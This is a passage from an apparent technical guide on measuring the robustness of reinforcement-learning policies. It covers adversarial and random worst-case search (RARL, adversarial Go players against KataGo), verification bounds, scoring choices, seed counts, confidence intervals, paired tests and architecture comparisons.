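Random sampling needs fewer tests than a grid when there are many parameters, but it can easily miss small failure regions. If the policy fails in 1% of the set, 299 uniform draws have a 95% chance of including a failure. If it fails in 0.01%, the same chance requires about 30,000 draws.

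Black-box optimisation methods use the returns found so far to choose the next condition, for example by making small changes to the worst one and keeping those that lower the return. They need no access to the network's weights. They can stop at a condition that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the set, so it helps to start from several different conditions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method of this kind for policies that play against others. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different bad cases rather than only the worst one.

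A **trained adversary** is a second policy trained to lower the return of the first. Unlike a fixed condition, it can respond to the state at every step, for example by pushing a robot just as the robot loses its balance. Training an adversary can take more compute than training the original policy.

Random changes are sometimes enough to expose a fragile policy, without a search that takes more compute. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested policies in Overcooked, a cooking game, after making up to three changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion on a counter. In one layout, policies scored 399.5 in the standard kitchen, 36.1 after random changes and 5.0 after changes chosen using the network's gradients. Random changes alone removed 91% of the score. The comparison also favours the search, because 36.1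 is an average over 40 random kitchens per policy, and the worst of those kitchens would be a fairer control.

In other tasks, random sampling misses more. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares removing some of a player's available actions at random with letting a trained adversary choose which to remove. In versions of Leduc, a simplified poker game, the adversary's advantage grew from 2.2 times with 50 states to 4.8 times with 5,531.

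The search must also account for how long each condition lasts. Zouitine and colleagues distinguish a static model, in which the dynamics stay the same, from a dynamic one, in which an adversary picks new dynamics at every step. If a robot's load is unknown but constant, an adversary that changes the load mid-stride may find failures that no constant load would cause.

### Training a policy against an adversary

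Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RARL, which trains a policy and an adversary together. The policy controls a simulated robot as usual. The adversary applies limited forces to chosen points on the body, such as Hopper's foot, and receives the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give both networks random initial weights.
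2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes in which both act, and update the policy to raise its return.
3. Hold the policy fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary to lower the policy's return.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat, for 500 rounds on most of the tasks.

Testing a finished policy requires only the third step. The limit on the adversary's forces determines how severe the test is. In training, this limit plays a role similar to $\alpha$ in CVaR, because a stronger adversary concentrates training on worse outcomes. If the adversary is too strong, the policy can't succeed and has little to learn from.

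Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different seeds. They tested frozen policies with changed torso masses (or pole masses for the pendulum) and changed friction, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah they varied both together. RARL policies kept higher returns than ordinary TRPO policies under most of these changes, even though the adversary had only pushed the robots during training. This supports the idea that learning to withstand pushes also helps with unfamiliar physics. The paper reports the mass and friction results only as graphs, and a sweep of fixed values doesn't establish the worst case.

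#### RARL in later comparisons

Zouitine and colleagues compared RARL with other methods on five simulated robots, with ten seeds each. They tested the policies across a grid of three physical parameters and recorded both the lowest and the average return. The table scales these returns so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. M2TD3 extends TD3 with an adversary that chooses the physical parameters directly. In NR-MDP, the adversary interferes with the policy's actions.

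| Method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation beat RARL even on the worst case, which it doesn't train for. However, RARL did better on Ant and HumanoidStandup, and domain randomisation did better on the other three robots (the paper's text reverses this). The results were also very noisy. On HumanoidStandup, the standard deviation of M2TD3's worst-case score was 3.32, more than three times the gap between 0 and 1.

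Testing on a grid of masses and frictions may not suit a method that trains against forces. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) used a test closer to RARL's own training, in which they froze each policy and trained new adversaries against it, with ten seeds. The table shows normalised returns on HalfCheetah. The paper's method, ROLAH, uses several adversaries, as RAP does, but trains only against those that currently do the most damage.

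| Method | No disturbance | Random action noise | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| RARL | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| RAP | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| ROLAH | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

RARL looks robust under random noise, where it ties with ROLAH, but it does hardly better than TRPO against a new adversary. It also had no advantage over TRPO on Walker2d (0.34 versus 0.36), although it did have one on Hopper (0.54 versus 0.42). A likely reason is that RARL's policy learns to resist the particular adversary it trained with, in which case testing against that adversary would overstate the policy's robustness.

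### Repeating the search after a change of network

An adversary trained against one network is also a poor test of another. The clearest example is the board game Go, where the opponent is part of the environment and the uncertainty set is every opponent that plays legal moves.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but researchers trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. Amateurs can beat this adversary, which wins by exploiting positions in which KataGo misjudges a ring-shaped group of stones. Other strong programs share this weakness, and most or all of them use convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board. A natural explanation was that such networks fail to recognise when a large ring is in danger.

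In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program is just short of superhuman strength when it uses 32,768 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches ahead before moving.

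The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the new transformer player, which used 512 visits. After the researchers trained the adversary further against this player, it won 78% of games, with the player using 65,536 visits. A tester who used only the original adversary would have concluded that the transformer had almost eliminated the weakness.

The two percentages don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the player had 128 times as many visits in the second test. Tseng and colleagues found that adversaries generally won less often when the player searched more, so the extra visits probably helped the player, and the gap at equal visits might well be larger. The 78% shows that replacing the convolutional network did not remove the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might.

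The fine-tuned adversary still exploits ring-shaped groups, but in a somewhat different way. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the research, cautions against reading much into which variant one adversary finds. Another training run might have found a different one.

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar improvement that still needs to be tested with a new search. Its network combines convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games from openings that contain the ring pattern, the existing adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the combined network 24% of the time. The old attack therefore transfers less well to the combined network, but the test didn't measure how often an adversary trained against that network would win. The vision-transformer result is a reason to expect a figure above 24%.

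#### When a search stalls

Even a new search for the worst case can make a policy look more robust than it is. Tseng and colleagues also tried to make KataGo robust by alternating for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo to beat it. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary did poorly unless KataGo searched very little, so those versions of KataGo looked robust. The adversary from the ninth round beat all of them.

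The final version of KataGo shows the same problem. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and then stopped improving. The ninth-round adversary, however, won 42% of games against the same player at 65,536 visits. Someone who had trained only the separate adversary might have wrongly concluded that the player was safe when it searched enough. The two adversaries had started from different networks and trained on different sequences of opponents. A tester should therefore run several searches for adversaries from different starting points and report how much computation each one used. These searches can take a lot of computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as retraining KataGo.

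*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that ordinary matches can also miss such weaknesses. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The study trained only one such opponent per agent, so some of that difference may come from luck in training.

### What a proof can add

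A proof can cover every condition in the set, including those nobody has tested. The one-line controller from the section on sensors and timing is simple enough for such a proof because the system has only one state variable and the policy has only one weight. The controller's formula shows that, without a delay, the machine settles for every motor strength between 0.222 and 2.444.

Formal verification is meant to provide the same kind of guarantee for larger systems by calculating what a network can output over a range of inputs. This is difficult for ReLU networks because each unit can be on or off. An 8–8 CartPole network has 16 hidden units, so a program that checked every on-off pattern separately would have 65,536 cases for a single decision. A 64–64 network would have about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Verification programs avoid checking each pattern separately by bounding many at once,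 but the bounds become looser as they pass through more layers and time steps.

A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast an output can change with an input, gives a simpler guarantee for one decision. Suppose a CartPole network scores a left push 2 points above a right push, and neither score can change by more than 10 points per unit of observation error. An error smaller than 0.1 changes each score by less than 1 point, so it can't reverse the choice. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy network with such a bound built in. The guarantee covers the policy's choice under small sensor errors, but it doesn't bound the return over 500 steps or cover a heavier pole.

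The same idea can guarantee a minimum expected return from tests on a grid of physical parameters. Suppose the tester rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1, and the expected return can change by at most 1,000 when all parameters move across their full ranges, and by proportionally less for smaller moves. If the tester divides each range into 20 equal parts and tests the centre of every cell, no untested condition can be more than 25 points worse than the nearest tested one. This takes 20 tests for one parameter, 8,000 for three and 3.2 million for five.

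Dong and colleagues prove a similar result for random sampling. In the one-parameter example, their formula gives 119 draws for a 95% chance of coming within 25 points of the worst case. However, the theorem assumes that the chance of a draw landing within a given distance of the worst condition is at least proportional to that distance. With uniform draws, this assumption is reasonable for one parameter but not for several. If the worst case lies in a corner of a five-parameter set, reaching the same accuracy would take about 300 million draws.

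Both arguments also depend on a limit on how fast the return can change, which tests alone can't establish. The steepest change between tested points may be smaller than the steepest change anywhere, and a robot's return can drop abruptly at the point where the robot starts to fall. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is hard to estimate, and they train adversaries instead. For a neural policy on a simulated robot, a Lipschitz calculation is therefore most useful for one to three parameters, and its guarantee depends on the assumed limit being correct.

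### When the worst case is implausible

A common objection to worst-case testing is that the worst condition may never occur. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller trained against an adversary that can choose physically impossible parameters. The controller has to give up performance in real conditions to do better in impossible ones. Zouitine and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind in their comparison, where RARL had a better worst case than TD3 but a lower average return.

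Dong and colleagues average over the worst few adversaries instead of using only the worst. This reduces the influence of one absurd case, but it does not help if all of the worst few are absurd, and it also gives less weight to a failure that could really happen.

Testers should justify the uncertainty set before the search. The policy should have to work in every condition in the set, so that any failure the search finds is one the policy should have avoided. Wang and Liu, for example, allowed only kitchens that could arise during ordinary play and limited the number of changes to three. In Go, the rules define the set, and a human expert has reproduced several of the attacks.

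Existing benchmarks don't always use realistic ranges. In the suite by Zouitine and colleagues, Hopper's torso mass varies from 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes its normal value of 3.53. The lightest torso has about 1/35 of the normal mass, so a low worst-case return on this set may have little to do with any robot someone would build.

A combination of values can also be implausible even when each value is within a plausible range. If a robot carries its heaviest load only on dry floors, the set should not combine that load with the friction of a wet floor. The tester has to write down such exclusions in advance, because almost any policy can pass if the tester may dismiss each failure as unrealistic after seeing it. If a search exposes a mistake in the set, the tester should correct the set for every policy and rerun every search.

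If the right limits are uncertain, the tester can search several nested sets, such as changes of up to 10%, 20% and 30%, and report the worst return found in each. A reader who considers a 30% change unrealistic can still use the result for 20%.

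## Scoring the results and choosing sample sizes

A test produces a return for every episode each policy runs under each condition. The tester then has to reduce these returns to a score and work out how much of any difference is due to chance. Both steps can change which policy ranks higher.

### Five scores for the same result

Suppose policy A's return falls from 1,000 to 600 when the physics changes, and policy B's falls from 500 to 450. Policies retrained under the new physics average 650. The table shows five ways to score both policies. For the normalised score, a random policy's return of 100 counts as 0 and an expert's return of 1,100 counts as 100.

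| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute return | $J(\pi,P)$ | 600 | 450 |
| Drop | $J(\pi,P_0)-J(\pi,P)$ | 400 | 50 |
| Retention | $J(\pi,P)/J(\pi,P_0)$ | 60% | 90% |
| Normalised score | $100\,\dfrac{J(\pi,P)-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$ | 50 | 35 |
| Regret | $J(\pi_P,P)-J(\pi,P)$ | 50 | 200 |

B has the smaller drop and the higher retention, but A earns 150 more under the changed physics, so A is the better choice for those conditions. Drop and retention measure how much a policy depends on its nominal conditions. They are useful for finding weaknesses but are a poor basis for choosing a policy.

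In the comparison with retrained policies, regret is the part of the drop in return that comes from a brittle policy. If policies A and B share one reference, regret ranks them exactly as absolute return does, but it also shows how much a better policy could gain. A is only 50 points below the reference, so most of its 400-point drop comes from the task becoming harder.

The nominal return alone is also a poor guide to robustness. Zhao and colleagues found that the algorithm with the highest training return was not the best one under changed conditions.

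#### Negative returns

Retention makes sense only if a return of zero means no performance, which isn't the case in many tasks. For the object-pushing task Pusher, Chen and colleagues list a return of −146.2 for a random policy and −23.97 for a trained PPO policy. If a policy's return fell from −24 to −48, its retention would be 200%, even though its penalty had doubled. On a reaching task in the same benchmark, a perfect policy scores 0, so its retention is undefined.

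Retention can also mislead when returns are positive. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of a task that always lasts 1,000 steps doesn't change which policy is better or the size of any drop. But it raises A's retention from 60% to 80% and B's from 90% to 97%.

The normalised score avoids these problems, provided $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ stay the same for every policy and condition. With the two Pusher returns as anchors, the fall from −24 to −48 becomes a fall from 100 to 80. However, the upper anchor can differ in kind between tasks. Chen and colleagues use an expert's return on Hopper, PPO's own nominal return on Pusher, and a physical limit on how many goals the agent can reach in one maze. A score of 100 is harder to reach on some tasks than on others, so an average over tasks combines scores measured against different standards.

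#### Success rates and averages over conditions

A success rate has a natural zero, so both the amount it falls and the fraction that remains after a change are meaningful. However, it ignores how close a failed run came to the success threshold. If success means balancing a pole for 500 steps, a policy that fails at step 499 scores the same as one that fails immediately.

The geometric mean of success rates across conditions is 0 if any one rate is 0. Rates of 90%, 90%, 90% and 0%, for example, have an ordinary average of 67.5% but a geometric mean of 0. The extrapolation score of Packer and colleagues has the same weakness. A measured rate of 0 may also be due to chance, because a policy that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all of 20 test episodes. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't help much, since the result depends heavily on the number chosen. Using 1%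 gives a geometric mean of 29%, while 0.1% gives 16%. An ordinary average reported alongside the lowest rate is easier to interpret.

A sweep over perturbation sizes can also be reduced to one number, the area under the curve of performance against size $\delta$, divided by the width of the sweep:

$$\frac{1}{\delta_{\max}}\int_0^{\delta_{\max}} J(\pi,P_\delta)\,d\delta$$

The table gives made-up success rates for two policies, with areas calculated by joining the points with straight lines.

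| Policy | No change | 10% | 20% | 30% | Area up to 20% | Area up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 90 | 60 | 20 | 85 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 75 | 72.5 |

C leads by 10 points if the sweep stops at 20%, and D leads by 2.5 if it continues to 30%. A tester should therefore fix the upper limit in advance and publish the whole curve. The area also gives every size equal weight, whereas conditional value at risk counts only the worst conditions. (Adkins and colleagues use "area under the curve" for something else, the average return during training.)

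### Training seeds and test episodes

Luck enters a test twice. Each training seed produces a policy with its own true success rate, and each test episode is a further random trial. Let $p$ be the average true success rate over all possible seeds and $v$ the variance between seeds. For a seed with true rate $p_s$, the outcome of one episode has variance $p_s(1-p_s)$, and the average of this over seeds is $p(1-p)-v$. With $S$ seeds and $n$ episodes for each, the mean success rate has variance

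$$\frac{v}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)-v}{S\,n}$$

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. Suppose $p=0.8$ and $v=0.0225$, so success rates typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.038 |
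| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.040 |

With five seeds, running 50 times as many episodes lowers the standard error only from 0.077 to 0.067, and more episodes cannot lower it further. Using four times as many seeds halves the standard error. Treating the 5,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.0057, about 12 times too small. To avoid this mistake, Chen and colleagues first average the episodes within each seed and then calculate the spread of the five averages.

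More seeds cost more training, so the best division depends on prices. If training one policy costs as much as $c$ test episodes, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

$$n=\sqrt{c\;\frac{p(1-p)-v}{v}}$$

episodes per seed. Packer and colleagues trained each policy for 15,000 episodes. If a test episode costs the same as a training episode, the formula gives about 300 test episodes per policy in this example. Beyond that, the money is better spent on new seeds.

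All of this applies to claims about a training algorithm. An engineer who wants to know whether one finished policy works does not need to train others with different seeds, and 1,000 episodes give a standard error of about 0.013.

#### Two groups of identical runs

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. Comparing the groups gave $t=-9.09$ and $p=0.0016$, both averaged over the training curve. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups have no true difference, as was certainly the case here.

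A result like this is less surprising if the split is extreme. Splitting ten typically spaced draws from a bell curve into the five highest and the five lowest gives a p-value of about 0.003. A researcher produces the same effect by accident when they try several versions of an algorithm on five seeds each and report the best.

### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. The standard interval is the mean of the seed averages plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple is 4.30 with three seeds, 2.78 with five, 2.26 with ten and 2.09 with twenty. In the example with 20 episodes per seed, five seeds give an interval from 59% to 101%, and twenty seeds give one from 72% to 88%. The method can produce an impossible value like 101% because it assumes that seed averages follow a bell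 curve, which isn't capped at 100%.

Many papers instead report the mean plus or minus one standard error, as Henderson and colleagues do in their tables. With five seeds, that range has only about a 63% chance of containing the true mean.

#### The bootstrap

The bootstrap doesn't assume a bell curve. A computer draws five values at random from the five seed averages, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It does this perhaps 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. It has to draw whole seeds because drawing individual episodes would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

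The bootstrap can't account for a type of failure that is missing from the sample. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from PuddleWorld, a small navigation task on which about 5% of DQN's training runs end very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures. In one such sample, the bootstrap and standard confidence intervals both lay above the true average. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task. A more cautious method captured the true average with ten runs, but its intervals were so wide that detecting a difference between two algorithms could take 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

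Estimates of how many seeds the bootstrap needs vary widely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) pooled results over 26 Atari games, resampling runs separately within each game, and got reliable confidence intervals from 10 runs per game. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, concludes that researchers need at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment before they can trust such intervals. The two studies used different summary scores, which may explain much of the gap. Ten seeds are probably too few for a robustness test on one task, because there are no other tasks to pool results with.

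#### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to one extreme score than the mean, and it varies less between experiments than the median. On the Atari games, establishing a 10% improvement took about 100 runs per game with the median and far fewer with the interquartile mean.

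The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of runs, but for robustness those may be the runs that matter. Suppose eight policies, trained with different seeds, succeed in 0%, 10%, 85%, 88%, 90%, 90%, 92% and 95% of episodes with a heavier pole. The mean is 69% and the interquartile mean is 88%, although a quarter of the policies hardly work. Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested and warn that the interquartile mean hides them. It works best for its original purpose, which is combining results from many tasks, some trivial and some nearly impossible. Applying it across the levels of a perturbation sweep would be a mistake, because the lowest quarter it drops would come mostly from the most severe perturbations.

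Two other summaries keep the failures visible. A performance profile, also from Agarwal and colleagues, plots the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. A tolerance interval, which Patterson and colleagues describe, estimates a range that contains the scores of most individual policies, rather than a range for the average score. Its simplest one-sided form needs 29 seeds to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of policies trained the same way will do better than the worst of those 29.

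### How many seeds to train

A tester can choose the number of seeds before the experiment by power analysis, which Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain for reinforcement learning. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference worth detecting and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the seed averages. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each algorithm needs about

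$$S \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. Halving the difference quadruples the number. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, applies the formula to a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes about 99.

Robustness tests often have a larger spread. In the example with $p=0.8$ and 20 episodes per seed, $\sigma$ is 0.17, so detecting a 10-point difference between two algorithms takes 47 seeds per algorithm. Running 1,000 episodes per seed reduces that only to 36. Five seeds would reliably detect only a difference of about 30 points. The formula also assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution and a known $\sigma$, so a tester who estimates $\sigma$ from a small pilot should use more seeds than the formula gives.

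### Paired tests

Comparing the same policies before and after a change requires far fewer seeds, because each policy can serve as its own control. The table shows made-up success rates for five CartPole policies.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 95% | 90% | 70% | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Heavier pole | 85% | 78% | 62% | 73% | 52% | 70% |
| Drop | 10 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

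If the tester treats the two rows as unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the drop runs from −10 to 30 points. Calculating the drop for each seed first gives an interval from 7.5 to 12.5. Pairing the scores this way narrows the interval because it removes the large differences in skill between policies, leaving only the small differences in how much each one loses. Pairing works best when both conditions also use the same starting positions and random draws. It helps much less when comparing two different algorithms, because seed 3 of PPO has little in common with seed 3 of SAC.

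#### LIBERO-MAX

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to 14 policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Many learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, but the method suits any frozen policy. Each policy attempts 8,000 pairs of episodes. The first episode in a pair runs normally. In the second, the computer restores the same starting state, replays the same actions until the arm approaches a chosen object, and then makes a change, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or inserting an obstacle. Each of the eight kinds of change is tested with 1,000 pairs.

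MolmoAct2, the best policy under both conditions, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. The paired results show how the drop of 13.4 points arose.

| | Succeeds with event | Fails with event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without event | 5,091 | 1,336 | 6,427 |
| Fails without event | 264 | 1,309 | 1,573 |
| Total | 5,355 | 2,645 | 8,000 |

The event turned 1,336 of 6,427 successes (20.8%) into failures. However, 264 other attempts succeeded only with the event, so the drop in the overall success rate understates how many successes were lost.

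The McNemar test uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. If the event had no overall effect on success, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. MolmoAct2 had 1,600 changed pairs, so the expected number of losses would be about 800, with a standard deviation of 20. The actual number was 1,336, nearly 27 standard deviations higher.

With so many pairs, any sensible test would detect the effect, but pairing matters more in small experiments. Suppose a policy attempts 100 pairs, of which 70 succeed both times, 15 fail both times, 12 succeed only without the change and 3 succeed only with it. Its success rate falls from 82% to 73%. An ordinary comparison of two independent groups of 100 gives a p-value of 0.13. The McNemar test compares the 12 losses with the 3 gains and gives 0.035.

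#### What the pairs add to the rates

Two success rates can be nearly equal even when many individual outcomes differ. The HiMem-WAM policy succeeded in 72.5% of 1,000 episodes with the normal camera and 72.6% when the camera shifted partway through. With the shift, 66 episodes went from success to failure and 67 from failure to success. Some of these may be borderline episodes whose outcome any small disturbance would change. Running each undisturbed episode twice with different random draws would show how many outcomes change without a disturbance.

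The choice of score also reverses the ranking of some policies, much as it did for A and B.

| Policy | Without event | With event | Drop | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 13.4 | 20.8% |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1% | 39.4% | 25.7 | 42.3% |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 11.0 | 56.1% |

SmolVLA has the smallest drop in success rate of all 14 policies because it had few successes to lose. On one group of tasks, it started at 0.4%. It also loses the largest share of its successes, which is the better measure of fragility here. However, each policy's share covers a different set of attempts, so a fairer comparison of two policies would use only the attempts that both complete when no event occurs. SmolVLA also reached the point that triggers the event in only 87.7% of episodes, compared with 96.6% for MolmoAct2. Zhang and colleagues rightly count the remaining episodes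 in the success rates, but those episodes can't be used to measure the event's effect.

The 8,000 pairs give very precise results for these 14 policies, but they don't measure how the results would change if someone trained MolmoAct2 again. In the variance formula, $S$ is 1 for each policy and $v$ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues state that their intervals leave out differences in training. The second-best policy reached 65.7% with events, 1.2 points behind MolmoAct2, and a new training seed could easily reverse that order.

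They also offer a version with 800 pairs, selected without looking at any policy's results. Its success rates and drops were all within 2.4 points of those from the full test, and it preserved 88 of the 91 pairwise rankings. For most purposes, the computing time for the other 7,200 pairs would be better used on a second or third training seed, if retraining is feasible.

### Correcting for many comparisons

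A robustness study may compare many algorithms under dozens of conditions. If 20 independent comparisons have no true differences and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Comparing every pair of 14 policies takes 91 comparisons, which at the same 5% risk would produce about 4.6 false alarms on average even if all the policies were equally good.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The Holm correction, which Zhang and colleagues use, gives the same protection and detects more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Suppose four comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.040. The Holm limits are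 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two pass and the procedure stops at the third. Only the first would pass under Bonferroni, and all four would pass without a correction.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, because readers take "not significant" to mean "no difference" and because enough data makes even a trivial difference significant. They prefer to report the size of each difference with an interval. This is good advice for the main results, but the intervals still need a correction for multiple comparisons, since the most impressive of 91 intervals is as likely to be a fluke as the most impressive of 91 tests. Each interval should be for the difference between two algorithms, because the algorithms' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero. This happens, for example, when two algorithms have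 20 seeds each, success rates 12 percentage points apart, and standard errors of 3.8 points each.

### What to disclose

A reader can check most of these points only if the report contains the following:

- The claim, and whether it concerns particular policies or a training algorithm.
- The number of training seeds, the number of episodes per seed in each condition, and any runs that crashed or that the authors left out.
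- How the authors chose each policy. Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting the best score reached during training, instead of the final one, can change results by more than the real difference between algorithms. Chen and colleagues test the final policy for every method except one, which keeps its own best-policy rule.
- The nominal and perturbed scores in their original units, beside any drop, retention or normalised score, with the score of the retrained reference.
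- The anchors for normalised scores, the threshold for success and the maximum episode length. Patterson and colleagues showed that cutting episodes short on MountainCar made an algorithm look both better and more consistent.
- The number of episodes in which the perturbation never took effect, and how the scores treat them.
- What each "±" means, how the authors calculated the intervals, and whether they resampled seeds, episodes or tasks.
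- Which episodes or seeds the authors paired, and the number of losses and gains as well as the net change.
- Every comparison the authors made, including those they dropped, and the correction they applied.
- The score of every seed under every condition, in a file that others can download and analyse again.

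## Comparing architectures under changed environments

To find out whether one architecture withstands a change in the environment better than another, a tester has to run several architectures in several environments. For example, an engineer may have to choose between a plain network and a recurrent one for a robot whose load will vary. An architecture sweep shows which network learns the task better, and a dynamics sweep shows how well one trained policy performs under a heavier load, but only a combined test shows whether the recurrent network loses less performance than the plain one when the load changes.

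### The crossed experiment

The test has five steps:

1. Train each architecture in the nominal environment with the same amount of experience, the same number of tuning trials and the same number of seeds.
2. Match the architectures' nominal returns as closely as possible.
3. Freeze every policy.
4. Run every policy under the same perturbations, with the same starting states and random draws.
5. Calculate how much each policy loses, and compare the losses between architectures.

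The second step is easy to skip, and the made-up CartPole returns below show why it matters.

| | Standard pole | Heavier pole | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 480 | 380 | 100 |
| Architecture B | 400 | 300 | 100 |

A scores 80 more than B with the heavier pole, but it also scores 80 more with the standard pole. The heavier pole lowers both scores by 100. An engineer should still choose A, but these returns are no evidence that its architecture withstands a heavier pole better.

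The quantity to test is the interaction between architecture and perturbation, which is the difference between the two drops:

$$I = \bigl[J_A(P_0)-J_A(P)\bigr]-\bigl[J_B(P_0)-J_B(P)\bigr]$$

Here, $J_A(P)$ is the average return, over seeds, of policies with architecture A under dynamics $P$. In the example, $I = 0$. A negative value would mean that A loses less than B.

When nominal returns differ, the interaction between architecture and environment change can depend on the choice of score. A and B have equal drops in return, but A retains 79% of its nominal return and B retains 75%, so A looks slightly more robust when scored by retention. If both architectures start at the same return, drop, retention and perturbed return all rank them the same way. Changing the scale also can't remove an interaction if A is ahead under nominal conditions and B is ahead under the change.

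One way to match returns is to save copies of the stronger network during training and use the one that scores about the same as the weaker network's final version. The tester should rerun the chosen copies on fresh episodes, since some will have matched by luck. An early copy may also be fragile simply because its training was incomplete, so the tester should report results for the fully trained version too. Choosing a task that both networks solve perfectly is simpler, but two policies with perfect scores can still differ in how close they come to failing.

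Each seed gives one drop, and the test compares the two architectures' drops. If drops vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 40 and each architecture has ten seeds, the standard error of $I$ is about 18. Reliably detecting an interaction of 30 would take about 28 seeds per architecture. Testing each architecture's drop separately does not show whether the drops differ. If A loses 25 and B loses 35, each with a standard error of 14, only B's loss is statistically significant, but the difference between the two losses is 10, with a standard error of about 20.

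### Wider networks

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, matched performance before comparing networks of different widths. Their method, ERNIE, trains teams of cooperating agents, such as traffic lights at neighbouring junctions. It adds a penalty to the training loss for the most that a small observation error could change an agent's output:

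$$R(o)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\bigl(\pi(o+\delta),\,\pi(o)\bigr)$$

The error $\delta$ can have any direction but a size of at most $\epsilon$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are.

The researchers trained policies with 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units and tuned the penalty strength for each width until all four performed similarly under light perturbation. As the test environment moved further from the training environment, the 32- and 64-unit networks lost much more performance than the 128- and 256-unit ones. Increasing the width from 128 to 256 units made little difference.

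Because the networks were matched, a head start can't explain the wider networks' advantage, but the strength of the penalty might. If the narrow networks needed a weaker penalty to keep up under light perturbation, they were also trained less to resist errors. The comparison therefore varies training as well as width, and repeating it with one penalty strength for all four networks would help separate the two. The comparison also doesn't show how width matters in ordinary training, since every network trained with the penalty.

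Bukharin and colleagues recommend wide networks and support this advice by proving that a sufficiently wide ReLU network can closely approximate a smooth function while remaining smooth itself. The proof shows that a suitable wide network exists, but not that training will find it or that a narrower network couldn't do as well.

### Memory

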